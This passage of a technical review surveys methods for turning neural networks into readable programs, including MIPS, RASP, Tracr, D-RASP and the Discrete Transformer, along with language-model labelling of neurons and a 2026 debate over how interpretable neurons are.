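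Michaud and colleagues say their Dafny proof covers any binary numbers, but the published code covers only lists of exactly ten bits and drops any carry out of the tenth place. That leaves 2²⁰ pairs of numbers, or about a million, which a computer could check one by one. The induction in the previous section would extend the result to any length if the loop ran to the end of the lists instead of stopping at ten. The researchers also had to write the proof's annotations by hand, so this part of Tegmark's plan was not yet automatic.

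### Which tasks MIPS solved

The benchmark has 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two short lists of integers into a new list. MIPS solved 32 of them, where a task counts as solved only if the extracted program is right every time. Michaud and colleagues wanted to test extraction, not training, so they removed any task that their networks had failed to learn. The success rate for arbitrary tasks would therefore be lower than 32 out of 62.

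The published results list which part of MIPS was responsible for each task, and they put the running count of even numbers under Boolean regression even though a count is an integer. Grouping the tasks this way shows where the method was strong:

| Method for finding the formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean regression | 15 | 10 | 7 |
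| Symbolic regression on integers | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None (MIPS not expected to succeed) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of the successes came from linear regression, on tasks such as adding up recent numbers or recalling an earlier one. MIPS mostly failed on the 27 tasks left to the formula search. It solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7.

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states almost form a lattice, but noise puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. This happened with the task of computing |current number| − |previous number|. A person could still spot the rule in the table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits exactly. In other cases the network had no discrete states to find. For example, the networks that reported which number had occurred most often so far used continuous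 quantities.

Some failures may have other causes. The researchers chose several tasks involving maxima because they expected ReLU networks to learn them easily, and a network with one hidden number did learn to track the largest number so far. But the usual formula for the larger of two numbers, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, has more than six symbols and uses division, which the search doesn't include. Assigning bits to clusters also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible assignments grows from 40,320 for three bits (eight clusters) to about 2 × 10¹³ for four bits (16 clusters). MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits (whether they contain an odd number of ones) but not for the last four.

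For modular addition, the lattice may be the wrong shape to look for. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports Fourier structure in recurrent networks trained on this task. If a network represents the remainders 0 to 4 as five evenly spaced points on a circle, no lattice can contain them all. Finding out whether the networks in the MIPS benchmark did this would require looking at their hidden states.

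GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not. It failed 13 that MIPS solved, including binary addition, and both failed on 19. The test was far from equal, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and saw one short example of an input and its output, whereas the networks had trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. GPT-4 Turbo's results also look erratic, since it solved addition in base 6 but not in base 2, and sums of the last four to seven numbers but not of the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark could never show that MIPS is better than a language model. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve any task that a language model failed, and in January 2024 it could. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is now only of historical interest.

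### How closely the programs follow the networks

MIPS is an explainer with no language model. Apart from training the target network, it uses only matrix algebra and search, and it draws on no examples of human-written code. It therefore cannot confabulate as a language model can, or reproduce a textbook adder just because the task resembles addition. In principle it could find an algorithm that nobody has written down, although the published examples are all simple, known procedures.

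The benchmark scores do not measure faithfulness, because they compare the program's outputs with the right answers and not with the network's internal steps. But MIPS builds the program to follow the network fairly closely. Each step corresponds to one step of the network, and the variables are labels for hidden states. For integer variables, the translation between variables and hidden states is only a change of scale, direction and offset, which leaves little room for extra computation.

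One of the clumsier programs, for example, outputs 1 when two input bits are both 1, which a person would write as "c and d". MIPS's program keeps two bits of memory and updates one of them with a six-clause expression that depends partly on earlier inputs. Working through the expression shows that this dependence never affects the output. It is probably a trace of past inputs that the network stores but doesn't use. A programmer who looked only at inputs and outputs would have no reason to include this dependence.

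The program is much less informative about how the network works within a single step. The adder's formula for the output digit uses exclusive or, but the network has only weighted sums and ReLUs. MIPS fits its formula to the lookup table, so the formula describes the result of the step but not how the neurons compute it. A researcher could not use the formula to predict the effect of removing one of the four neurons.

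The larger limitation is that MIPS chose and trained all of these networks itself, so it could search for a very small one and then pick the version with the simplest weights. Somebody who wants to understand an existing network can't replace it with a smaller one, because the replacement may have learned a different algorithm. MIPS is therefore better suited to finding a program for a task than to explaining a network that is already in use.

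### Follow-ups to 2026

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) later went further in designing networks for extraction. Their Discrete Transformer, described in *Weights to Code*, is a restricted transformer in which each attention head learns to copy a single number from one position and each small MLP combines only two numbers. The network can blend several options at first, but a temperature setting falls during training and forces it to pick one. After training, symbolic regression finds a formula for each MLP, and the method assembles the parts into Python.

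This network does not need discrete hidden states, so the method also works with continuous quantities. Zhang and colleagues extracted accurate programs for five such tasks, including a moving average and a damped oscillator. On integer tasks from the MIPS benchmark, the method did about as well as MIPS, with 99% accuracy on binary addition compared with 100% for MIPS. Like MIPS, it did not solve the hard cases, reaching 67% on binary division by 3 and 2% on motion in a magnetic field. The comparison is a little unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues report perfect MIPS scores on the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, which are not among the 62 tasks in the published MIPS results.

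They also showed how much the design of a network can influence the algorithm it learns. One task simulates a mass on a spring, where x is the input force and y the position. MIPS's program for it simplifies to the first line below, and the Discrete Transformer usually learned the same rule. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent positions from the network, it learned the second:

```
y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t
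y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}
```

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two rules produce the same outputs once the simulation is under way, as do the two absolute-value networks described earlier.

Ginn and colleagues applied the clustering of the 1990s to real languages. They extracted transducers, which are state machines that also write output, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". During training they added a penalty that pushes the network to behave more like a finite-state machine. They then split any cluster that led to conflicting moves for the same input letter. For Zulu, the extracted transducer got 69% of unseen word forms right, compared with 83% for one written by hand and 0% for two older learning algorithms. An expert needs about forty hours to write such a transducer by hand. The method did less well at predicting pronunciation from spelling,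 possibly because the network reads from left to right and the sound of a letter can depend on the letters after it. Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate, efficient tools, so they scored the transducers on correct word forms and not on agreement with the networks they came from.

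## Transformers converted to programs in the RASP language

State machines suit recurrent networks but fit transformers badly, because a transformer works on all its tokens at once and computes in layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) therefore introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language designed for describing what transformers compute. Researchers have since tried three ways to turn a transformer's weights into a program of this kind: training a second network to do the translation, translating the weights directly and then shortening the result, and building a transformer that is easy to translate.

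### Select, aggregate and elementwise operations

Every RASP variable is a list with one entry per token. The two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`, hold the input tokens and their positions. For the input "a b a", they are [a, b, a] and [0, 1, 2].

An elementwise operation changes each entry independently of the others, as an MLP layer does. For example, `tokens == "a"` gives [1, 0, 1].

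A select operation compares entries at every pair of positions and records the answers in a grid, which corresponds to the attention pattern of a head. Here each row is a position that looks for information, and each column is a position it might take information from:

```
select(tokens, tokens, ==)

       a  b  a
  a    1  0  1
  b    0  1  0
  a    1  0  1
```

An aggregate operation takes such a grid and a list, and for each row it averages the list entries at the selected columns. If a row selects only one column, the operation copies that entry, so it can also move letters around. To reverse "hey", a program matches each position with the one equally far from the other end of the word and aggregates the tokens, which gives "yeh". Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected columns in each row. For the grid above it gives [2, 1, 2], the number of times each token occurs.

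A program that finds the more common of two letters could look like this:

```
is_a   = (tokens == "a")                    # [1, 0, 1]
is_b   = (tokens == "b")                    # [0, 1, 0]
all    = select(1, 1, ==)                   # every row selects every column
frac_a = aggregate(all, is_a)               # [2/3, 2/3, 2/3]
frac_b = aggregate(all, is_b)               # [1/3, 1/3, 1/3]
answer = "a" if frac_a > frac_b else "b"    # [a, a, a]
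```

RASP excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A select operation can compare only two positions at a time. The RASP compiler can calculate from a finished program how many layers and heads are enough for the task.

A RASP program shows what a transformer could do, which may differ from what a trained one does. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task and rewarded it for matching both the right answers and the attention patterns of their RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy with the intended patterns. They report that without the reward for matching attention patterns, training only occasionally finds the RASP solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the match varied between tasks and was only partial for reversing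 a string.

### Tracr turns programs into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated the step from program to network with *Tracr*, a compiler that converts a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training. The source program therefore serves as ground truth, a correct explanation of the network that is known in advance. Most interpretability research lacks this because nobody knows what program a trained network runs.

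The compiler, Tracr, first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates the operations one by one. A select becomes the part of an attention head that matches queries with keys, and an aggregate becomes the part that copies information. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which for letters and other categories is a lookup table with one entry per possible value. Finally, Tracr arranges these blocks in layers and fills in the weight matrices.

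One of the example programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network has 14 numbers per token in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is "x", and one holds the running fraction. Only one MLP layer and one attention head contribute to the computation.

Tracr reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable throughout the computation. Trained networks rarely keep their variables this separate. Lindner and colleagues say their compiled models are not necessarily realistic, although training could in principle produce the same weights. The compiled models also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary transformers that becomes important below.

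*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents another compiler, which converts programs in a different language into transformers for the same purpose. The language is modelled on the rule systems that cognitive scientists use.

### A decompiler trained on compiled networks

Tracr turns programs into weights, so it can produce any number of pairs of weights and source code. A network can then train on these pairs to predict the source code from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained one on about 533,000 pairs in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*.

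A generator wrote the programs at random, because there were too many to write by hand. It starts with a pool containing only `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly picks a RASP function, fills in the arguments with suitable variables from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. Functions that are common in hand-written programs are more likely to be picked. After a while, the generator starts removing each variable from the pool once it has been used. Most functions take several inputs and all give one output, so the pool shrinks until only the program's output is left. A filter rejects programs that Tracr cannot compile correctly or quickly. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines.

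The decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. It takes the target network's weights as input and generates code. Each weight matrix is flattened into a list of numbers, labelled with its shape, layer and role, and supplied as one input token. The output has four tokens per line of code, one for the function and three for its arguments.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new random programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each token after seeing the correct program up to that point. In the other, it had to write the whole program by itself, as it would in actual use.

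| Result | Shown the correct program so far | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the source | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports the 30% from the left column and the 73% from the right column, which it gives as "more than 70%". Only the right column is relevant to a network whose program is unknown.

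In 47% of the cases, the decompiler wrote a program with the right outputs but different code from the original. Some of these differences are harmless. In one example, the two programs differ only in that one applies the absolute value to a count and the other applies ReLU. A count is never negative, so both operations always give the same result. Tracr would build the same lookup table for both, so nobody could tell from the weights which one the source contained. Other programs in this group may describe steps that the network does not take.

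In a sample of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program in the dataset on 1,000 inputs, and about 5% had an exact duplicate. Some of the exact recoveries may therefore be due to memorization.

A network that takes another network as input is sometimes called a meta-model. *Towards meta-models for automated interpretability* (Langosco et al., 2024) uses this term and also aims to recover RASP programs from Tracr's networks. Its co-author William Baker had worked on the same problem in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023).

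### Why compiled weights are an easier target

Success on compiled networks may not carry over to ordinarily trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros arranged in regular patterns, as Thurnherr and Riesen point out, while training produces dense and irregular weights. As the section on MIPS described, a network can also store any mixture of its variables and still compute the same outputs. Tracr never mixes variables, so the decompiler has never had to separate them.

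More training data would not easily solve this, because nobody has the source code for trained networks. A trained network may also have learned something that no short RASP program describes. The decompiler would still output a program, which would look like any other but could be a confabulation, a fluent statement that the network's internals do not support.

Researchers have looked for a middle ground between compiled and trained networks. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of compiled networks by training a single matrix that maps it to a smaller one, so the variables have to share space as they do in trained networks. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training a decompiler on such compressed networks, and a later benchmark, InterpBench, uses transformers trained to follow a known circuit. The size of the decompiler is a separate problem. The best one has about a thousand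 times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion.

### Writing a transformer out as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite the target network's weights as a very long program and then delete everything that makes little difference. The method doesn't involve training a decompiler, and it works on transformers with the GPT-2 architecture that were trained in the usual way.

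Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), has the same kinds of operation as RASP but follows a real transformer more closely:

- `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. The score comes from a table of numbers, which is part of the program.
- `aggregate` converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes a weighted average over the current position and those before it.
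- `element_wise_op` applies any function to each position separately.
- `project` turns a variable into a score for every possible next token. The program adds up these scores and predicts the token with the highest total.

A program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`, which record each token and its position as lists of 0s with a single 1. If the only tokens are the letters a and b, `token` is (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b.

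The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start it is the token's embedding plus the position's embedding, where an embedding is the list of numbers the network stores for that token or position. An attention head multiplies a query from one position by a key from another. Both are sums of two parts, so the product has four terms:

```
(token + position) × (token + position)
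   = token×token + token×position + position×token + position×position
```

Each term becomes one `select` line. The program can multiply the network's matrices together in advance, which leaves a table with one row and one column per token or position. A person can read a table of letters against letters, whereas the network's internal dimensions usually mean nothing by themselves. A wider residual stream also doesn't make the program longer.

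Before each attention or MLP step, layer normalisation subtracts the average from the numbers in the stream and divides them by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream at once, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the network works almost as well if a constant replaces the standard deviation, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned trained language models to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

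Huang and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds exactly, there is a D-RASP program with the same outputs as the transformer. Their proof constructs the program from the weights, one layer at a time. Suppose the stream before a layer is a weighted sum of the program's variables. Then each head's scores are a sum of `select` lines, and its output is a weighted sum of new variables, one for each old variable that the head could copy. The MLP becomes an elementwise operation. The stream after the layer is therefore also a weighted sum of variables, so the same construction works for the next layer.

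### From 16 million lines to three

A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines, but the length grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads, each layer first adds four new variables for every existing one, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues then try to split the MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number. Each layer therefore multiplies the variables by ten, so the initial two become 2,000 after three layers. In the fourth layer, every head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which accounts for 4 × 2,000² = 16 million of the 16,201,616 lines in the full four-layer program.

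The program is far too long to read, and even writing it out would be wasteful, so Huang and colleagues prune in three stages. They start with connections between whole components, then expand the remaining ones into separate paths through the network, and finally consider individual `select` lines. A single connection deleted in the first stage can correspond to a huge number of lines.

To decide what to delete, Huang and colleagues give each connection a gate, a trainable number that represents the probability of keeping it. When a gate closes, a constant replaces whatever flowed through the connection. This is a form of ablation in which training chooses the constant that does the least damage, instead of using zero or the average. The gates are trained with two goals, to keep the outputs close to the original network's and to keep as few connections as possible. This is a variant of edge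 pruning, a method for finding circuits. The same training run finds the constants for the simplified layer normalisation. By changing the weight on the second goal, they get programs ranging from long and accurate to short and less accurate.

They then try to replace what remains with primitives from a library of simple operations. For example, a `select` table might turn out to mean "same token" or "one position earlier", and an MLP might pick the largest entry. They keep a replacement only if the program still behaves like the network.

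Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction. An input counts as a mismatch if the two answers differ anywhere. Huang and colleagues accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense, and they report the shortest program that passes.

In the task of finding the most frequent letter, both the network with one layer and the one with four layers shrank to the same three lines, from 56 and 16,201,616:

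```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no `select`, so every position gets the same weight. For "a b a" it averages (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which gives (2/3, 1/3). The second line uses these shares as scores for the letters. Since 2/3 is larger than 1/3, the program outputs a. (The real inputs also contain a marker at each end, which lowers the shares to 2/5 and 1/5 and leaves the answer unchanged.) This is a shorter form of the earlier RASP program, extracted from a trained transformer rather than written by a person.

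### What the networks had learned

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with up to four layers on inputs of fewer than about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They were testing a conjecture from earlier work, including *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if the task has a short program in a suitable version of RASP. If the conjecture is right, networks that generalise may contain such programs, and decompilation should find them.

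Eleven tasks were algorithmic puzzles. On eight of them, at least one network generalised, and the method recovered a program from it. On the other three, no network generalised and the method failed. Some examples:

| Task | Best accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 99.7% | Average the letters and output the largest share |
| Sort a list of numbers | 100% | Find the smallest number above the current one |
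| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | Look up the next number in a table, with special rules for starting and stopping |
| Copy a list without repeats | 99.1% | Find the current item in the list and output the one after it |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | 0% | None |
| Parity of a string of bits | 63.2% | None |
| Binary addition | 0% | None |

The copying program needs two steps of attention. First, every position records the token just before it. Then the current position attends to a position whose recorded token matches its own token, and outputs the token there. If the list is "c a b" and the network has just written c, it attends to the a, because c came before it, and writes a. Interpretability researchers already knew this mechanism from language models and call it an induction head. Here the method found it automatically. The program works for lists of any length,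 whereas a circuit would need a connection to every position where the next item might be.

For sorting, the extracted program differs from the one that Lindner and colleagues compiled. For each number in the list, theirs counts how many others are smaller and moves the number to that position. The trained network writes the sorted list one number at a time. When it is sorting 10, 15, 4, 9 and has just written 9, its attention is strongest on 10, the smallest number larger than 9. When no larger number exists, the attention spreads out, and an MLP turns this into the signal to stop. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two networks produce their output in different ways, but it shows that even when a person writes a sensible program, training may find a different one.

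In another program, the network had to say which symbols could come next in a string of nested brackets, at most four deep. It averages everything read so far, which gives shares and not counts. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is one divided by the length and can serve as a unit. The network allows another opening bracket as long as

```
share(opening) - share(closing) < 4·share(start marker)
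```

Multiplying both sides by the length shows that this means fewer than four brackets are open.

The networks trained on addition and parity had not learned a general method, so there was none to extract. The addition network got only half its answers right even at the lengths it was trained on. MIPS's recurrent network could take in one pair of digits at a time and store the carry, but this transformer read both numbers before it began to answer. In the original RASP, a short program can compute parity by counting the ones and taking the remainder after division by two. A short program in the full language therefore does not guarantee that training will find it, and versions of the conjecture use restricted languages, such as RASP-L in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*.

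### When decompilation fails

The other 17 tasks were formal languages, in which strings follow a fixed rule. Fourteen networks generalised to longer strings, and the method recovered programs from nine of them. It failed on all three networks that did not generalise.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that do not generalise to the transformers rather than to the method. They argue that such networks probably rely on a tangle of heuristics, so there may be no short program to find. This explanation fits the other five failures less well. Those networks were 100% accurate at every length tested, and the method failed on them because it could not replace their layer normalisation with a linear version. One of the five tasks was a language equivalent to a memory that can be set and read, and theory predicts that no program for it exists in the relevant version of RASP.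 But another was the bracket language with a maximum depth of three. The method found programs for depths two, four and twelve, and it would be strange if only depth three had no simple algorithm. More likely, that network used layer normalisation in a way the method can't express. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple algorithm.

Some networks can also be decompiled even though they don't generalise. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points on a version of the majority task with three interleaved strings. None of them generalised, but two could be decompiled. They also took six networks that were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on and poor beyond them, and required a match only at the training lengths. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, linear layer normalisation still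 reduced the match to nearly zero, although these networks gave the right answers.

Where the method works, the results are fairly stable. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, even though pruning left seven different circuits. The program does not record which head or layer performs each operation, so these differences do not appear in it.

The programs are not always easy to read, however. Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are tables of numbers or functions that a person has to study through examples. The researchers understood the sorting program, for instance, only after looking at a heat map of its attention scores.

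It is harder to establish whether the programs are faithful to the network. Before pruning, each line comes from the network's own weights, so a program is much more closely tied to the network than one that only fits its outputs. But the method then trains replacement constants and new, split MLPs to preserve the outputs, and these could compute some steps differently from the original. Match accuracy would not reveal this, because it compares only predictions. It averaged 95% for the finished programs, so the program's predictions still differ somewhere from the network's on about one input in twenty.

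### Building a transformer for extraction

The Discrete Transformer from the previous section, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids the tangle by restricting the network before training. Its precursor, the Transformer Program from *Learning Transformer Programs* by Friedman and colleagues (2023), is a transformer with built-in constraints that let it be converted directly to code after training. The Transformer Program's variables were mostly categories, such as letters, whereas the Discrete Transformer works with ordinary numbers and arithmetic formulas.

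Each component of the transformer appends its output to a list as a new number, rather than adding it to a shared residual stream, where it would mix with other components' outputs. Nothing overwrites these numbers, and later components select their inputs from them.

An attention head does a good deal of computation to choose which number to copy, so Zhang and colleagues do not look for a formula for this step. They run the trained network on test data and check whether each head always looks a fixed number of positions back or picks the largest or smallest number among the most recent few. Some heads fitted neither pattern, but these did not affect the answer on the benchmark.

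The formulas for the MLPs come out cluttered. In the program for the parity of the last two bits, V0 is the current bit, and two heads have both fetched the previous bit as V1 and V2:

```
V3     = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Parity is hard to recognise in this expression. But if we write x for the current bit and y for the previous one, multiply out the brackets and round, the output is x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Zhang and colleagues use algebra software to make such simplifications.

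The programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 integer tasks, but Zhang and colleagues had left out MIPS benchmark tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules their formulas could not express. Extraction takes a few minutes to several tens of minutes per network.

The Discrete Transformer's constraints also limit what it can compute. A small network could not learn the parity of the last three bits with the usual limit of two inputs per MLP, but it did with a limit of three. Each attention head fetches one number, so combining information from many positions takes several layers, and some computations need more layers as the input gets longer. A standard Discrete Transformer cannot compute even the average in the majority program. Zhang and colleagues had to allow softer attention before it could learn to compute a running mean.

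Most inputs also had a fixed length of ten, and some of the programs depend on that length. To compute a running sum, the network writes each total and reads it back as part of its input. The extracted program adds the latest total to the number nine positions earlier. That number is the next one in the list only if the list has exactly ten items, so the program would give wrong answers for a list of eleven. The programs from D-RASP, by contrast, had to match their networks on lengths up to 150.

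Removing the MLPs changed the learned algorithm, as hiding recent positions did in the spring task. The network could no longer compute the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, so it learned to use attention to find the larger number and copy it.

### What each method requires of the target network

The success rates below come from different tasks and different definitions of success, so they do not rank the methods.

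| Method | Suitable target networks | Success in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decompiler (Thurnherr and Riesen) | Compiled by Tracr from 5 to 12 lines of RASP | 73% of programs computed the right function |
| D-RASP (Huang and colleagues) | Small GPT-2-style transformers that work with linear layer normalisation | Programs for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages |
| Discrete Transformer (Zhang and colleagues) | Trained from scratch in a restricted design | 20 of 24 integer tasks solved perfectly |

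Like MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can produce a program for a task but can't explain an existing network. The trained decompiler works on existing weights, but so far only on weights whose source code was already known. Of the three methods, only D-RASP has explained ordinarily trained transformers.

Each of those transformers learned one narrow task, whereas a language model learns many from varied text. Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program. They suggest that it may contain short programs for particular jobs, since real language models have induction heads, which do what their copying program does. They have not yet tested their method on a language model.

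## Neurons and attention heads explained by a language model

Nobody has yet decompiled a whole language model, but researchers can use one language model to explain another's components one at a time. For a neuron, the explanation is usually a label, a short phrase describing the text that strongly activates the neuron. For an attention head, it can be a Python program. Neither method requires a specially simplified target network.

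### Label, simulate, score

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues describe the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023):

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly, with the activation written next to each token, and writes a label.
2. A simulator, which is also GPT-4, sees only the label and some text. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
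3. A script calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

Suppose a neuron fires on calendar words, but GPT-4 labels it "names of months". On an invented text of five tokens, the activations might be:

| | The | May | fair | ends | Friday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "names of months" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
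| Predicted from "months and weekdays" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |

To get the score, the script subtracts each row's average and checks whether the two rows deviate from their averages in the same places. For "names of months":

```
                       The   May   fair   ends   Friday
real - 3               -3     5    -2     -3      3      squares add up to 56
predicted - 2          -2     8    -2     -2     -2      squares add up to 80
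product                 6    40     4      6     -6      sum = 50

score = 50 / sqrt(56 · 80) = 0.75
```

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and a score of 0 means there is no such relationship. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation the label accounts for, which is 56% here.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's labels captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 real neurons, or 1.7%. The label "names of months" would therefore put the invented neuron among the best-explained 1.7%, even though the label doesn't cover Friday.

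In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's neuron labels more rigorously. They treated a label as the claim that a neuron fires on all text about a concept and on no other text. Even the labels that had looked most reliable had high error rates. They also intervened on the neuron's activation and observed the model's behaviour, to test whether the rest of the network uses the neuron as a source of the concept, and found little or no causal effect.

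A label can score well and still fail these tests because of the text used for scoring. OpenAI's method combined excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly with random ones, and random text seldom contains words that are similar to the neuron's triggers but don't activate it. A label that confuses months with calendar words loses little of its score on a passage about football. The causal result is harder to interpret because other neurons may carry the same information. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, and some may compensate for a changed neuron, as backup heads did when Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads. A label can therefore be right about when a neuron fires even if changing that neuron has no effect.

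### The case that neurons were readable all along

For years, the usual explanation for such low scores was that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the leading theory, called superposition, a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, hoping that each would have one meaning.

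Nick Cammarata argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata started OpenAI's labelling project, helped propose superposition, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. He blames the poor results on weak tools, flaws in early network designs and a failure to notice what a neuron's inputs have in common.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as proof that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *'Neural Networks Are Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The new label is better because it predicts the response to flames, which "cats and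 cars" does not.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds.

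When a neuron does respond to different things, he thinks the usual reason is "recursive generalization", in which the neuron comes to respond to related inputs step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

A more capable explainer can find connections that a weaker one would miss. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words too.

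### From 1.7% to 90%

Three figures cited in the debate over the essay measure different things. The 70% figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons.

| Share | Model | What was counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | The label predicts more than half of the variation |
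| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

With a sample of 500 neurons, chance would shift the 70% by only about four points either way, if the neurons were judged correctly. The 2023 and 2026 results are hard to compare because the criterion changed. A neuron counted in 2023 if a label predicted its activations well, and in 2026 if its activations had one main meaning, which is a judgement about what belongs together. The calendar neuron has one main meaning, but a label for it could still score badly if the neuron fires much more on some weekdays than on others for reasons the label doesn't mention.

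The Qwen3-32B figure changes the unit as well. In models of this kind, a neuron multiplies two numbers, each calculated from the residual stream:

```
activation = SiLU(gate) × up
```

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Because `up` can be negative, the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls each one a pole. A neuron that fired positively on Colorado and negatively on tax law would count as two poles with one role each, rather than one neuron with two unrelated roles.

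Cammarata says the share also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. Weak activations tend to bring in related topics. A *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, he put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. He calls such percentages a rough guide and advises against relying on them too heavily.

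Mowshowitz considers the work a solid contribution, but he also concludes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same network, so changes in model design can't explain the difference between them. It must come from better tools, a more lenient criterion or both. To separate these effects, someone would have to rerun the 2023 scoring method with a current model as explainer and simulator.

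### What the companion paper tested

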